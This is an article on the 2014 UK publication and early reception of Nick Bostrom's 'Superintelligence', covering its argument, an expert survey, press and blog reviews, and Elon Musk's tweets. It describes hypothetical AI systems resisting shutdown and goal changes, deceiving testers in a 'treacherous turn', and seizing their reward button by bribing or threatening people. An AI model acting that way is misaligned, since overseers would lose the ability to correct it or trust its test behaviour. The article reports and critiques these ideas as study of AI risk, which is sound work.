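# The UK publication and first reception of Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence", July to September 2014

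## The book and its publication on 3 July 2014

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a book by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people, and how people should prepare. Oxford University Press (OUP) published it in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States two months later. By "superintelligence" Bostrom means any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody had built one in 2014, and he did not say that anybody was about to. He argued that if one were ever built, its makers would probably have one chance to give it the right goals, and that they should start learning how to do so long before they needed to.

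Until then, most of the people who wrote about the subject were science-fiction authors, futurists and members of internet discussion groups. In *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a profile for *The New Yorker*, Khatchadourian recounts Bostrom's complaint to a reporter a year later that cranks had traditionally occupied the field and that serious academics stayed away for fear of being taken for cranks too. As an Oxford professor published by a university press, Bostrom was harder to dismiss.

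### Bostrom and his institute

Bostrom was forty-one that summer. According to Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, his first degree, at Gothenburg, covered philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence, and he then studied physics, computational neuroscience and more philosophy. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose members hoped to use technology to lengthen human life and extend human abilities. A few years later he introduced the term "existential risk" into philosophy, meaning a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined.

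In 2014 Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute he had founded at Oxford University in 2005. By its own account, FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The money came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million. FHI's share was enough to fund a few people for three years. Its staff did not have to teach, and they worked on questions that few other academics were willing to study. In the early years they wrote mostly about the ethics of human enhancement. According to Ough, they turned towards AI in the early 2010s, when machine learning began to advance quickly.

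*Superintelligence* began as the AI chapter of a broader book on existential risks, which also had chapters on topics such as bioengineering and nanotechnology. The AI chapter kept growing until Bostrom pasted it into a new file. He already had a public reputation by the time OUP published the book. According to Integral Options' *Nick Bostrom* (2014), a blog post that reprints his biography from that September, he was the youngest person in the top fifteen of *Prospect* magazine's World Thinkers list that year.

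### The argument

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) has fifteen chapters, on subjects ranging from the economics of a world full of digital workers to the number of stars a civilisation could reach. To follow the reviews, a reader needs only the central argument, summarised below.

1. Machines may one day reach human-level intelligence.
2. If they do, superintelligence may follow quickly.
3. Almost any final goal would give a superintelligence the same instrumental goals, which are things an agent pursues because they help with its final goal.
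4. A superintelligence with a badly chosen final goal would therefore resist correction.
5. So people must solve the control problem, the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers would want, before one exists.

Bostrom is cautious about the arrival of human-level machines. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview for the Oxford Martin School, he describes the AI of the day as mostly specialised systems that could play chess or rank search results. He writes in the preface that his argument does not depend on any coming breakthrough, and that superintelligence seems "somewhat likely" to arrive this century. He also notes that forecasters since the 1940s have tended to put intelligent machines about twenty years ahead, and that the date has receded by one year every year. He takes this to show that the pioneers misjudged the difficulty of the task,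 not that the task is impossible.

The claim that superintelligence may follow quickly goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. In 1965 Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than they could. Its successors would be better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In Bostrom's formula for the speed of this process, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the design effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the system supplies most of its own design effort, each improvement increases that effort, and progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as fast. The speed therefore depends largely on how fast the difficulty would rise,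 which nobody in 2014 had a way to measure.

Bostrom makes the rest of the argument through his best-known thought experiment, which he had been using since 2003. A machine whose owners tell it to make as many paperclips as possible improves its own design and becomes superintelligent. Bostrom holds that its intelligence need not lead it to reject that goal as silly. By intelligence he means skill at finding means to an end, and he holds that more or less any level of it can go with more or less any final goal.

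A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips would have a reason to stay switched on, because it can't make any more once it is off. It would also have a reason to protect its goal, because if somebody changed the goal to staples, the world would end up with fewer paperclips. Greater intelligence, better technology, and more metal, energy and land would all raise its output. Nobody programmed any of these aims into the machine, and none of them has much to do with paperclips. A machine with the final goal of proving theorems would have the same reasons to pursue them.

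Its owners might notice the factory spreading and try to switch the machine off, but by then it can out-plan them and has a reason to stop them. Bostrom expects that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. He also warns of a "treacherous turn": while people can still stop a machine, its best plan may be to behave well, so good behaviour in tests proves little about what it will do later. In the end the machine turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclips and the factories that make them. It needs no malice towards people to do this, because they are in the way and are made of material it can use.

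In his eighth chapter, Bostrom considers the obvious fix, which is to ask for a fixed number of paperclips. He replies that a machine told to make at least a million could never be perfectly certain that it had counted correctly, so it would still have a reason to make more. This reply assumes that people would build the machine to keep acting for any gain in certainty, however tiny, and much of the example's force depends on that assumption.

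Bostrom sorts possible solutions to the control problem into methods that limit what a machine can do, such as sealing it off from the outside world or fitting tripwires that shut it down, and methods that shape what it aims at. He trusts the limits less, since a superintelligence might find a way around them. Shaping its aims is also hard, because programmers would have to express human values in a form that a machine could act on, and nobody knew how. The work has to be done before a superintelligence is built, because the failure he describes would leave nobody able to try again.

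Bostrom qualifies each step of this argument with "may" or "probably". He writes in the preface that many of the book's points "are probably wrong", and adds in an endnote that he does not know which. He still thinks the usual view, that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now, is worse. This is a fair defence against a critic who would reject the whole book over one bad guess, but it gives little help to a reader who wants to know which guesses matter most.

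### The owl on the cover

The book opens with a fable that parallels its argument. In "The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows", a flock tired from building nests decides that life would be easier with an owl to help. The owl could look after the old and the young, and keep watch for the neighbourhood cat. Only Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. Pastus, the elder, answers that finding an owl's egg will be difficult enough and that taming can wait. The flock flies off to search. The two or three sparrows who stay behind to work on taming soon discover how hard that is without an owl to practise on.

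The owl on the cover comes from this fable and stands for superintelligence. Pastus's answer is the one Bostrom expected from AI researchers. But Bostrom also lets Pastus be partly right, since the sparrows who stay behind make slow progress. FHI's researchers had the same difficulty, because they were trying to work out how to control a kind of machine that did not exist. Bostrom writes that nobody knows how the story ends, and he dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers. OUP cut those closing lines when it ran the story on its blog in August as *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (2014).

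### What AI researchers expected

Bostrom relied on a survey of experts for the question of timing, rather than on his own judgement. In 2012 and 2013, he and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who also worked at FHI, had sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts. They asked by what year the respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The book gives the median answers, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the same medians along with the response rates.

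| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
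| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The median respondent in 2012 and 2013 gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040. The sample leaned towards people with a prior interest in the question. About two thirds of the replies came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and the largest group wanted AI research to aim at general intelligence. Only 29 of the most cited authors answered. The averages exclude the 28 respondents who ticked "never" for the 90% mark, which can only make the average date for that mark earlier. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI, refused to take part and called the exercise biased and a waste of time.

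Müller and Bostrom also asked what would happen after human-level machines arrived. The median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity and a 52% chance of a good or extremely good one. People from the general-intelligence conferences put the chance of the worst case, an existential catastrophe, at 24%, while the most cited authors put it at 8%.

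Bostrom told his readers to take the respondents' dates with "some grains of salt". He thought the respondents were too confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2075 or even 2100. But he expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be faster than they did. He also thought a very good or very bad outcome was more likely than a middling one.

### Publication

*The Bookseller*, the magazine of the British book trade, reported on 21 November 2013 that OUP had bought the book, under the headline "Superintelligent Swede snapped up by OUP". The book was at first due in June 2014, according to *Age of Wonder*, a post on the blog We Make Money Not Art that included pre-order links and notes on Bostrom's keynote at a festival in Eindhoven. The talk already contained the paperclips and the survey's 90% date of 2075, so he had tried out the main material on a general audience before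 the book reached the shops.

AI was in the news by then. In January, Google had bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general-purpose learning machines. On 1 May, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned in *The Independent* that the creation of AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Bostrom knew many of the people involved. His acknowledgements thank DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, Hawking's co-signatories Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and Elon Musk, whose tweets would put the book in the headlines in August.

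The hardback came out on Thursday 3 July. In *Nick Bostrom*, a review for the journal *Minds and Machines*, Thorn gives the price as £18.99 and the length as 328 pages, plus sixteen of front matter. The fifteen chapters fill 260 of those pages and the endnotes another 44. OUP's description, which also appears in *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford Martin School's page for the book, calls the writing "so lucid that it somehow makes it all seem easy". In the preface, Bostrom says he tried to make the book easy to read, but adds, "I don't think I have quite succeeded". Several reviewers agreed.

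The Oxford Martin School, the part of the university to which FHI belonged, announced the book the same day. It quoted Bostrom's statement from the preface that superintelligence may be the most important and most daunting challenge people have ever faced, and is "probably the last challenge we will ever face". The full sentence includes the words "whether we succeed or fail", so it does not simply predict doom. In his view, success would leave people with a machine able to take on whatever came next. The announcement also included his comparison with animals, which the preface makes using gorillas. The fate of many animal species now depends more on people than on the animals themselves, and the fate of people could depend on machines in the same way.

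At one o'clock that afternoon Bostrom presented the book at the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a London society that holds public lectures. The event was oversubscribed, and the Future of Humanity Institute was directing people to a waiting list. Others could listen live online. Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, chaired the event. He was a friendly choice, since he is one of the people Bostrom thanks for especially detailed comments on the manuscript.

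In the lecture Bostrom went through the routes to superintelligence. One was whole brain emulation, copying a brain's structure into a computer, which he thought possible but technologically very far off. He was much bolder about what would happen after machines reached human level. The technology blog 33rd Square, in *Nick Bostrom on Superintelligence*, quotes him as saying that people should take seriously scenarios in which superintelligence followed "within hours, minutes or days", as well as ones in which it took a few years. "I don't see it taking decades," he added. The blogger took this to mean that a fast takeoff was highly probable, which goes further than what Bostrom said. Even so, Bostrom expected a much faster transition than the researchers in his own survey did. The most cited authors surveyed gave only even odds of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level machines.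 Because his claim was only about the speed of that last step, a listener who thought human-level machines were a century away could have accepted it.

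## The first reviews, July and August 2014

Few national publications reviewed *Superintelligence* in its first weeks. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, a round-up on the discussion site MetaFilter, lists reviews in four British publications, the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Economist* and *The Telegraph*. Their reviewers took the subject seriously but found the book hard to read or thought superintelligence was a long way off. Bloggers and academics who already knew the field challenged Bostrom's arguments in more detail.

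### The newspapers in July

The *Financial Times* had recommended the book as summer reading by the day it came out. Its science editor, Clive Cookson, reviewed it on 13 July and found Bostrom's case convincing. He thought the risk was large enough for society to start working out how to give future machines good values. He also complained that the writing sometimes became "opaque", and blamed Bostrom's background as a philosophy professor. *The Philosophers' Magazine* repeated the word in a facetious round-up of reviews, and wondered whether Bostrom might be a robot himself.

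Amazon's page for the US edition later carried a more flattering extract, in which Cookson writes that there is "no doubting the force" of Bostrom's arguments and calls the problem a research challenge worthy of the next generation's best mathematical talent. The remark about mathematical talent comes almost word for word from the book, so Cookson was probably repeating Bostrom's assessment rather than giving his own.

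Caspar Henderson reviewed the book for *The Guardian* on 17 July, together with *A Rough Ride to the Future* by James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis. Henderson pointed out that even the most sophisticated machines so far were intelligent "in only a limited sense", and that hopes of AI soon overtaking people had first collapsed in the 1960s. He also reported that some of Bostrom's colleagues thought nuclear war and future weapons based on nanotechnology or biotechnology were greater threats. Even so, he concluded that "one would be ill-advised to dismiss the possibility altogether".

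Bostrom would not have disputed the history, since he tells much the same story of failed forecasts. The colleagues' ranking is more awkward for him, because they worked on the same kinds of risk. But someone could rank nuclear war first and still think superintelligence deserved far more attention than the handful of people then working on it could give.

### The bloggers

Reviews in academic journals took much longer to appear. *Futures*, for example, received Miles Brundage's review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), on 4 September 2014 and published it online in August 2015. The detailed criticism in summer 2014 therefore came mostly from blogs.

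Some of the bloggers had followed Bostrom for years. According to his *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), Lincoln Cannon got a Kindle copy in late July and first compared the chapter on a superintelligence's motives with a paper Bostrom had published in 2012. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is his claim that high intelligence does not guarantee sensible goals. John Danaher, an Irish academic who writes about law and philosophy, made the same comparison and found little difference between the two versions.

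Danaher began a series of posts about the book on 27 July. Until then the debate had mostly taken place on internet forums, and Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence*, called it "something of a relief" to have a detailed and "reasonably sober" academic treatment. He then went through the central argument step by step, looking for places where it might fail.

In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), Danaher considers an objection from moral philosophy. Some philosophers hold that there are moral facts, and that anyone who truly believes one will feel moved to act on it. A superintelligence would presumably discover more facts than people do. If these included moral facts, it might realize that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and stop.

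Bostrom has three replies. The machine's final goal might be strong enough to override any moral belief. The machine might never acquire such beliefs, because intelligence in his sense is skill at getting what one wants, which may not require knowing moral truths. Or it might have nothing that works like a belief or a desire. Danaher thought a committed believer in moral facts would reject the idea of an overriding goal, and he had trouble imagining a machine without anything like beliefs. He found it harder to answer the second reply, that skill need not bring moral knowledge. He was inclined to accept a version of the objection, but he was unsure of it, and with so much at stake he thought people should proceed "as if" Bostrom were right.

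Two days later Danaher reached the chapter that asks whether doom is the default outcome, which he considered the most important in the book. He called its argument "highly speculative" and said that it rested on some "pretty wild assumptions", including that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everybody else. Testing a machine in a sealed environment before releasing it might seem an obvious safeguard, but Bostrom replies that the machine could behave well during the test and betray people later, which he calls the treacherous turn. Danaher accepted that a machine could deceive its testers, but thought the idea had "profound epistemic costs" because no amount of good behaviour could rule out a later betrayal. For all anybody knew, he argued, a dangerous machine might already exist and be hiding its powers.

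This worry arises because a test is informative only if safe and unsafe machines tend to get different results. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks a machine is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe machine passes the test 99% of the time, and an unsafe one that is clever enough to pretend passes 98% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the machine is safe from 50% to only about 50.3%.

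But the difficulty applies only to machines that can plan a deception, and there was no sign of one in 2014. It also applies only to evidence from behaviour, so a way of inspecting a machine's inner workings might avoid it. Danaher suspected that Bostrom would discount the danger if there were enough evidence against it, but he could not find that qualification in the chapter.

Danaher's post of 31 July, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (4)* (2014), discusses the hope that careful programmers could simply give a machine harmless goals. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbade it to touch the facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. The machine might fully understand that its makers had jokes in mind, but it would take their intentions into account only as a means of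 producing smiles.

Danaher also wondered whether a machine could stop once it was, say, 95% sure of having made enough paperclips. Bostrom replies that it might reach 95% in a way that people would not find sensible. "I don't know what to make of all this," Danaher wrote. He could not tell whether these outlandish possibilities would become likely once a machine was clever enough to find them. This is a real weakness in the chapter, because Bostrom can think of a way round each safeguard but cannot show how probable any of these ways is.

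Brian Clegg, a science writer, reviewed the book in July on his own website, Popular Science, which is unrelated to the American magazine of that name. He gave it three stars but called it a "magnificent conception" and thought every philosophy undergraduate should have to read it. In his view only the first handful of chapters were for everyone, and the rest was more like a textbook. He would have liked a whole chapter on science fiction, whose writers had often explored the same problems more readably. Bostrom gives about half a page to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, although Asimov spent much of his career writing stories about how such laws would go wrong.

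Clegg also thought Bostrom had assumed two things he needed to prove. One was that people could not contain a superintelligence. Clegg wanted more about basic ways to turn it off, including shutting down the power station that supplied it. Bostrom's answer is again the treacherous turn, in which a machine that expected a shutdown would give nobody a reason for one until it had another source of power. Clegg's remedy would work against a machine that revealed its intentions too early, and Bostrom has no proof that a real one would wait.

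The other assumption was I. J. Good's claim that a machine cleverer than people would be better at designing machines. Clegg suspected that none of the million most intelligent people on Earth could design a powerful computer at the level of its components, so general intelligence might not bring that particular skill. He was wrong to say that the book accepts Good's claim without analysis, because Bostrom spends a chapter on how fast a machine might improve itself. His example is also weaker than it looks, because large teams design computers, and a machine able to run many copies of itself could work as a team too. But his doubt is still important, because Bostrom defines superintelligence as superiority in virtually all domains, including computer design, and so assumes a skill that a real machine might lack.

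Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was the most enthusiastic of the early reviewers. He announced his review on his blog in July, and the Swedish magazine *Axess* published it in its sixth issue of the year. In *Superintelligence review*, his own English translation, Häggström (2014) writes that the book might turn out to be the most important alarm bell since *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. He admired Bostrom for questioning his own arguments as hard as other people's, but warned that the difficulties, mounting chapter after chapter, might make some readers give up hope.

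Häggström also directed his readers to "I Still Don't Get Foom", a blog post in which the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether machines would go from human level to superintelligence as quickly as Bostrom expected. Häggström thought this argument deserved serious attention. One of Häggström's readers, who was halfway through the book, asked how a computer without a body could be a threat, since somebody has to mine the iron, make the wire and build the factory before a machine can fill the universe with paperclips. Häggström replied that such a computer would not need humanoid robots, and referred him to a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a machine gets what it needs by mail order.

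### The August reviews

By the time the next two national reviews appeared, Elon Musk had tweeted about the book and it was in the news. *The Economist* ran its review, "Clever cogs", on 9 August. The reviewer wrote that Bostrom had been forced to spend much of the book on "speculations built upon plausible conjecture", but still called it valuable. The reviewer argued that bringing a second intelligent species into the world would have consequences "far-reaching enough to deserve hard thinking", even if the prospect seemed remote.

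Tom Chivers reviewed the book for *The Telegraph* the next day. He called it "a damn hard read", though a rewarding one. He explained the danger with the paperclip example and with a machine whose goal is to calculate pi to as many digits as possible. Such a machine might turn the whole solar system and its neighbours into computing material to calculate faster. The pi machine illustrates Bostrom's point more clearly than the paperclip example does, because its goal requires no physical product.

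Chivers later wrote a book about the people who worry about AI and try to think rationally about it. *The Bookseller* reported that Weidenfeld & Nicolson had won a three-way auction to publish it, and it came out in 2019 as *The AI Does Not Hate You*.

### The complaint that the book was speculative

Bostrom had expected this complaint. In a preface passage reprinted in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), he apologises for the "unsightly smudge" of words such as "possibly" and "probably", and says he placed each one deliberately. He also calls the book "likely to be seriously wrong and misleading", though better than ignoring the subject.

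On 10 August an Amazon customer who described himself as an AI professor wrote that he had known about the idea of runaway self-improvement since he was a graduate student in the early 1980s, but had never examined its dangers in any detail.

Bostrom's defence works against people who ignored the subject without giving a reason. Ignoring it also assumes either that superintelligence is very far off or that controlling it will be easy, and few of those people had argued for either assumption. The defence does less to answer Danaher, who had examined the argument and found that it relied on several uncertain assumptions. He set it out as three main claims: that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, that it could have almost any final goal, and that it would probably want unlimited resources. If a reader gave each claim an 80% chance and treated them as independent, the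 chance that all three were true would be about 51%. At 50% each, it would be 12.5%. Even the lower figure would be alarming for a risk of extinction, which is why Danaher could call the argument speculative and still want people to act on it.

### The complaint that the book was hard to read

Bostrom partly agreed with the criticism that the book is hard to read. He says in the preface that he wrote it for an earlier version of himself, and that this "could prove a narrow demographic". He uses words like "modulo", "percept" and "irenic" without explaining them. His caveats make him harder to accuse of overconfidence, but they also slow the reader down.

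Other reviewers did not find the book difficult. Häggström thought Bostrom's clear thinking kept it readable. He noted that James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* was written in more popular and less technical language, but he still recommended *Superintelligence* to anyone who meant to read only one book on the subject. A customer who had received a free copy through Amazon's reviewing programme found it conversational and "accessible to the layman". The disagreement probably has a lot to do with the reviewers' backgrounds and audiences. Häggström was a mathematician who had been writing about the subject for more than a year, while Cookson and Chivers had to judge the book for newspaper readers who might be new to it. Clegg's distinction between early chapters for everyone and later ones for students explains most of the difference.

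### The complaint that the danger was remote

Henderson and the *Economist* reviewer both thought that superintelligence was a long way off but worth thinking about anyway. Bostrom's own position was similar, since he had not predicted an early arrival. Häggström thought it hard to say whether 2030 or 2200 was the more realistic date. Bostrom's case for starting early depends both on when the machines would arrive and on how long the control problem would take to solve. If solving it took fifty years, the work would already be urgent even if the machines were sixty years away. Neither Bostrom nor any of the reviewers had an estimate of how long it would take.

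The reviewers' sense that machines with broad abilities were far off looks mistaken in late 2026. When Henderson wrote that the most sophisticated machines were intelligent in only a limited sense, the best AI systems were each built for a narrow range of tasks. A single AI model can now hold a conversation on almost any subject, write software and prove mathematical theorems, although no public model is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

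## Elon Musk's tweets of August 2014 and the coverage they drew

A month after *Superintelligence* came out in Britain, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX and was far better known than Bostrom. He wrote: "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom. We need to be super careful with AI ..." He also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, the less technical book that Häggström had mentioned in his review. In another tweet he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence. Unfortunately ..."

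A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing left to do. Musk's tweet expressed the fear that people might have the same role, becoming unnecessary once they had created a superior kind of mind. The blog kottke.org called the tweet a succinct summary of Bostrom's argument, but it covers only the bad outcome. Bostrom thought the outcome depended on whether people solved the control problem in time, and Musk's call to be "super careful" is the only hint of that in the tweets.

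The comparison with nuclear weapons suited the book, whose last chapter likens people facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb. But Henderson had reported that some of Bostrom's colleagues worried more about nuclear war.

### The date of the tweets

The copies of the tweets in news reports are dated Sunday, 3 August 2014. But several reporters wrote that Musk had recommended the book on Saturday, and Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) dates the recommendation to 2 August. Time zones probably explain the difference. California is seven hours behind Coordinated Universal Time in August, so a tweet sent from there after 5 p.m. on Saturday could carry Sunday's date.

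Musk's other tweets that weekend fit this explanation. Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* (2014) dates his tweet praising the film *Guardians of the Galaxy* to Saturday. He recommended the book an hour later, according to Cheredar's *Elon Musk calls Artificial Intelligence 'potentially more dangerous than nukes'* (2014), on the technology site VentureBeat. The boot-loader tweet seems to have followed on Sunday.

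### What Musk had already said about AI

Musk had publicly expressed worry about AI since at least the spring. The website Emerj, which later compiled his statements on AI, lists an April video in which he and the investor Steve Jurvetson joked about the *Terminator* films. Jurvetson mentioned that SpaceX had named its computer centre after Cyberdyne Systems, the company in the films whose AI, Skynet, tries to exterminate humanity.

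Musk had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January. In March he joined Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in backing Vicarious, a San Francisco company that wanted to build a computer that thinks like a person.

On 17 June, two interviewers on the American business channel CNBC asked Musk why he had invested in artificial intelligence. Glenn Beck's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk fears the potential dangerous outcomes of artificial intelligence* (2014), a post on the radio host's website, gives part of the transcript. Musk said he was not looking for a return on the investments and liked to "keep an eye on what's going on". He thought there was "potentially a dangerous outcome", and mentioned *Terminator*. When Kelly Evans, one of the interviewers, asked what anybody could do about the danger, he answered, "I don't know." She half-jokingly suggested escaping to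 Mars, and he replied that the AI would follow people there pretty quickly.

Musk noted that the people who built the machine in *Terminator* had not expected it to turn on them. Readers of LessWrong, a discussion site where many people had followed Bostrom's work for years, disagreed about whether the example helped. In *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a thread about the interview, one reader complained that the film makes people imagine an evil genius. He had dismissed every warning about AI for that reason until he came across the paperclip example. Another pointed out that Skynet attacks only after its operators try to switch it off, a motive much like the instrumental goal of staying switched on. A third objected that Musk's good intentions counted for little if his money paid for AI that nobody had made safe.

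Musk had expressed much the same view in a television interview in June, before he recommended the book, but Emerj found that the interview drew little attention. His August tweets added a blunt comparison with nuclear weapons and named Bostrom's book. Bostrom had thanked Musk in the acknowledgements, so the two were already in contact before the tweets.

### How reporters described the book

News sites reported the tweets within a day, and the large American broadcasters had covered them by Monday, 4 August. The Christian Science Monitor said that Twitter users had shared or liked Musk's recommendation thousands of times. Mashable wrote that the comparison with nuclear weapons might be the most controversial thing he had ever said about technology.

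The hardback was not yet on sale in the United States. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, wrote for ABC News that it would come out there on 1 September. Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2014) said it would appear "in English next month", although it had already been on sale in English in Britain for a month.

Few of the reporters showed any sign of having read the book. ABC described it neutrally in one sentence, as a book about what would happen when machines became more intelligent than people and whether AI would save or destroy humanity. Scripps News' *Why Elon Musk Is Comparing Artificial Intelligence To Nukes* gave nearly the same description and credited it to the summary on Amazon. CBS News' *Elon Musk* called it only "a book on computer intelligence" and named neither the book nor Bostrom. The *Monitor* gave more detail, including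 the full title, the publisher and Bostrom's university, and explained that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more intelligent.

The Independent's *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'* had one of the better summaries. It explained that the first superintelligence might gain an advantage over everybody else, that one with the wrong attitude to people could be disastrous, and that a good one could bring enormous rewards. Most other reports left out the rewards.

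*The Independent* misreported the survey of experts, saying that 90 per cent of top researchers expected human-level AI between 2075 and 2090. The median respondent had given a 90 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2075, and even odds by 2040. The 90 per cent was that respondent's confidence, not the share of researchers who agreed. The mistake made the experts seem to expect the machines decades later than they did. The following May, The Register's interview with Bostrom, *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising* (2015), gave the same dates and said most researchers thought nothing would happen before then.

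Some reports relied on other outlets' coverage. On 5 August the science news site redOrbit published one that drew on ABC News, VentureBeat, Business Insider and the *Daily Mail*. It also repeated, from Business Insider, Bostrom's remark at an earlier conference that people should be scared, but "scared about the right things". When Emerj's founder later tried to establish what Musk had said about AI, he found that most articles repeated one reporter's version of another's account.

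### Robots

Many of the reports on Musk's warnings used the word "robot", which appears in neither warning. IBTimes' *Elon Musk* said that *Superintelligence* "involves a robot uprising". The Verge, in *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'potentially more dangerous than nukes'* (2014), took him to be comparing "sentient networked robots" with nuclear weapons. VentureBeat illustrated its report with a stock picture of a "robot cyborg war machine". Scripps ended with two possible futures, in which robots either wage war on people, as in *Terminator*, or use them as batteries, as in *The Matrix*.

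Musk was partly responsible for this, since he had brought up *Terminator* in June and several reporters reused the quotation. However, the danger Bostrom describes does not require robots or hostility.

The difference affects what a reader would do about the problem. Someone who fears a robot uprising might think it is enough to keep weapons away from machines or avoid building machines that can hate. Neither precaution would help against a machine that pursues a harmless-sounding goal too well and can persuade people to act on its behalf.

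Defense One, an American site that covers military affairs, published Pasick's article under the headline *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. Despite the headline's reference to robots, the article gave one of the most accurate explanations of the week. It quoted from an online paper in which Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would share human values such as curiosity or concern for others. Bostrom wrote that it would probably be easier to build one that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi.

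Pasick also used an example from Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, in which a machine can only answer questions and its makers press a button to reward it for each good answer. The machine's goal is to get as many button presses as possible.

1. The machine works out that it could get more presses if it controlled the button itself.
2. It bribes or threatens somebody into building equipment that it can use outside the laboratory.
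3. It turns much of the Earth into machinery that protects the button and presses it constantly.
4. It lists whatever might interrupt the presses in future, with people near the top.

The machine begins with no body and no ill will, and it needs a human accomplice before it can do any physical damage. A reader who got past the headline would have understood why Bostrom was worried. Pasick ended with an unrelated thought experiment about a malicious future AI that tortures copies of people who failed to help create it, which may have undone some of that understanding.

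Bostrom rejected the robot version in the interview that the Oxford Martin School republished on 24 September. He said his concern "has nothing in particular to do with robotics", because the danger lies in a machine's mind, not its body. He blamed films and novels for what he called "good-story bias". A story needs human heroes and a struggle they might win, so nobody makes a film in which nothing unusual happens until everybody suddenly dies. He thought something like that was far more likely than a battle against a robot army.

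### "Potentially"

Musk wrote that AI was "potentially" more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Without that word, the sentence seems to be about the AI of 2014.

Most headline writers kept Musk's "potentially" or replaced it with "could" or "may". *The Independent* left it out of the headline but kept it in the article. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, went further in *Elon Musk* (2014), writing that AI "will be" more dangerous than nukes. In *Artificial Intelligence could be 'worse than nukes,' Tesla CEO Elon Musk says*, for Digital Trends, Edelstein used "could" but put "worse than nukes" in quotation marks, although Musk had not written those words. Edelstein also concluded that Musk did not like robots and had "chosen to opt out" of AI, despite having just reported that Musk was investing in AI companies.

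*The Times* of London ran its report on 5 August under the headline "Artificial intelligence 'may wipe out the human race'". The headline was closer to Bostrom's book, which mentions extinction, than to Musk's tweets, which do not.

### The objection that AI was still primitive

In his review for *Futures*, which he revised in July 2015, Miles Brundage wrote of Bostrom that "mischaracterizations of his ideas and those of his endorsers abound in the media". Brundage objected to opinion pieces that tried to refute Musk and others by listing what current AI could not do. In his view, their writers missed Bostrom's point that making superintelligent machines safe could be hard enough to justify starting decades in advance.

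One of his two examples is an article from the Monday after the tweets, in which Derrick Harris, who covered data and computing for the technology site Gigaom, called Musk's fear "a bit absurd". *When Data Becomes Dangerous* (Low, 2014) reprints the article. Harris had talked a lot with machine-learning researchers and knew that even a system for recognising dog breeds took a great deal of manual work. He thought people would get a superintelligence only if they set out to build one, and that the danger was therefore "entirely preventable". He worried more about companies and governments using AI to exploit personal data, and noted that Tesla's cars collected plenty of it.

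Brundage's criticism is fair about the dogs, since Bostrom had described the AI of the day in similar terms and did not expect superintelligence soon. But it is a little hard on Harris, who was answering two tweets about a book he called "forthcoming". Musk's tweets did not mention decades of preparation, and "increasingly probable" could easily suggest that the machines were close. Harris's claim that the danger was preventable is the weaker part of his article, because DeepMind had already set out to build general-purpose learning machines and Google had just paid for it to continue.

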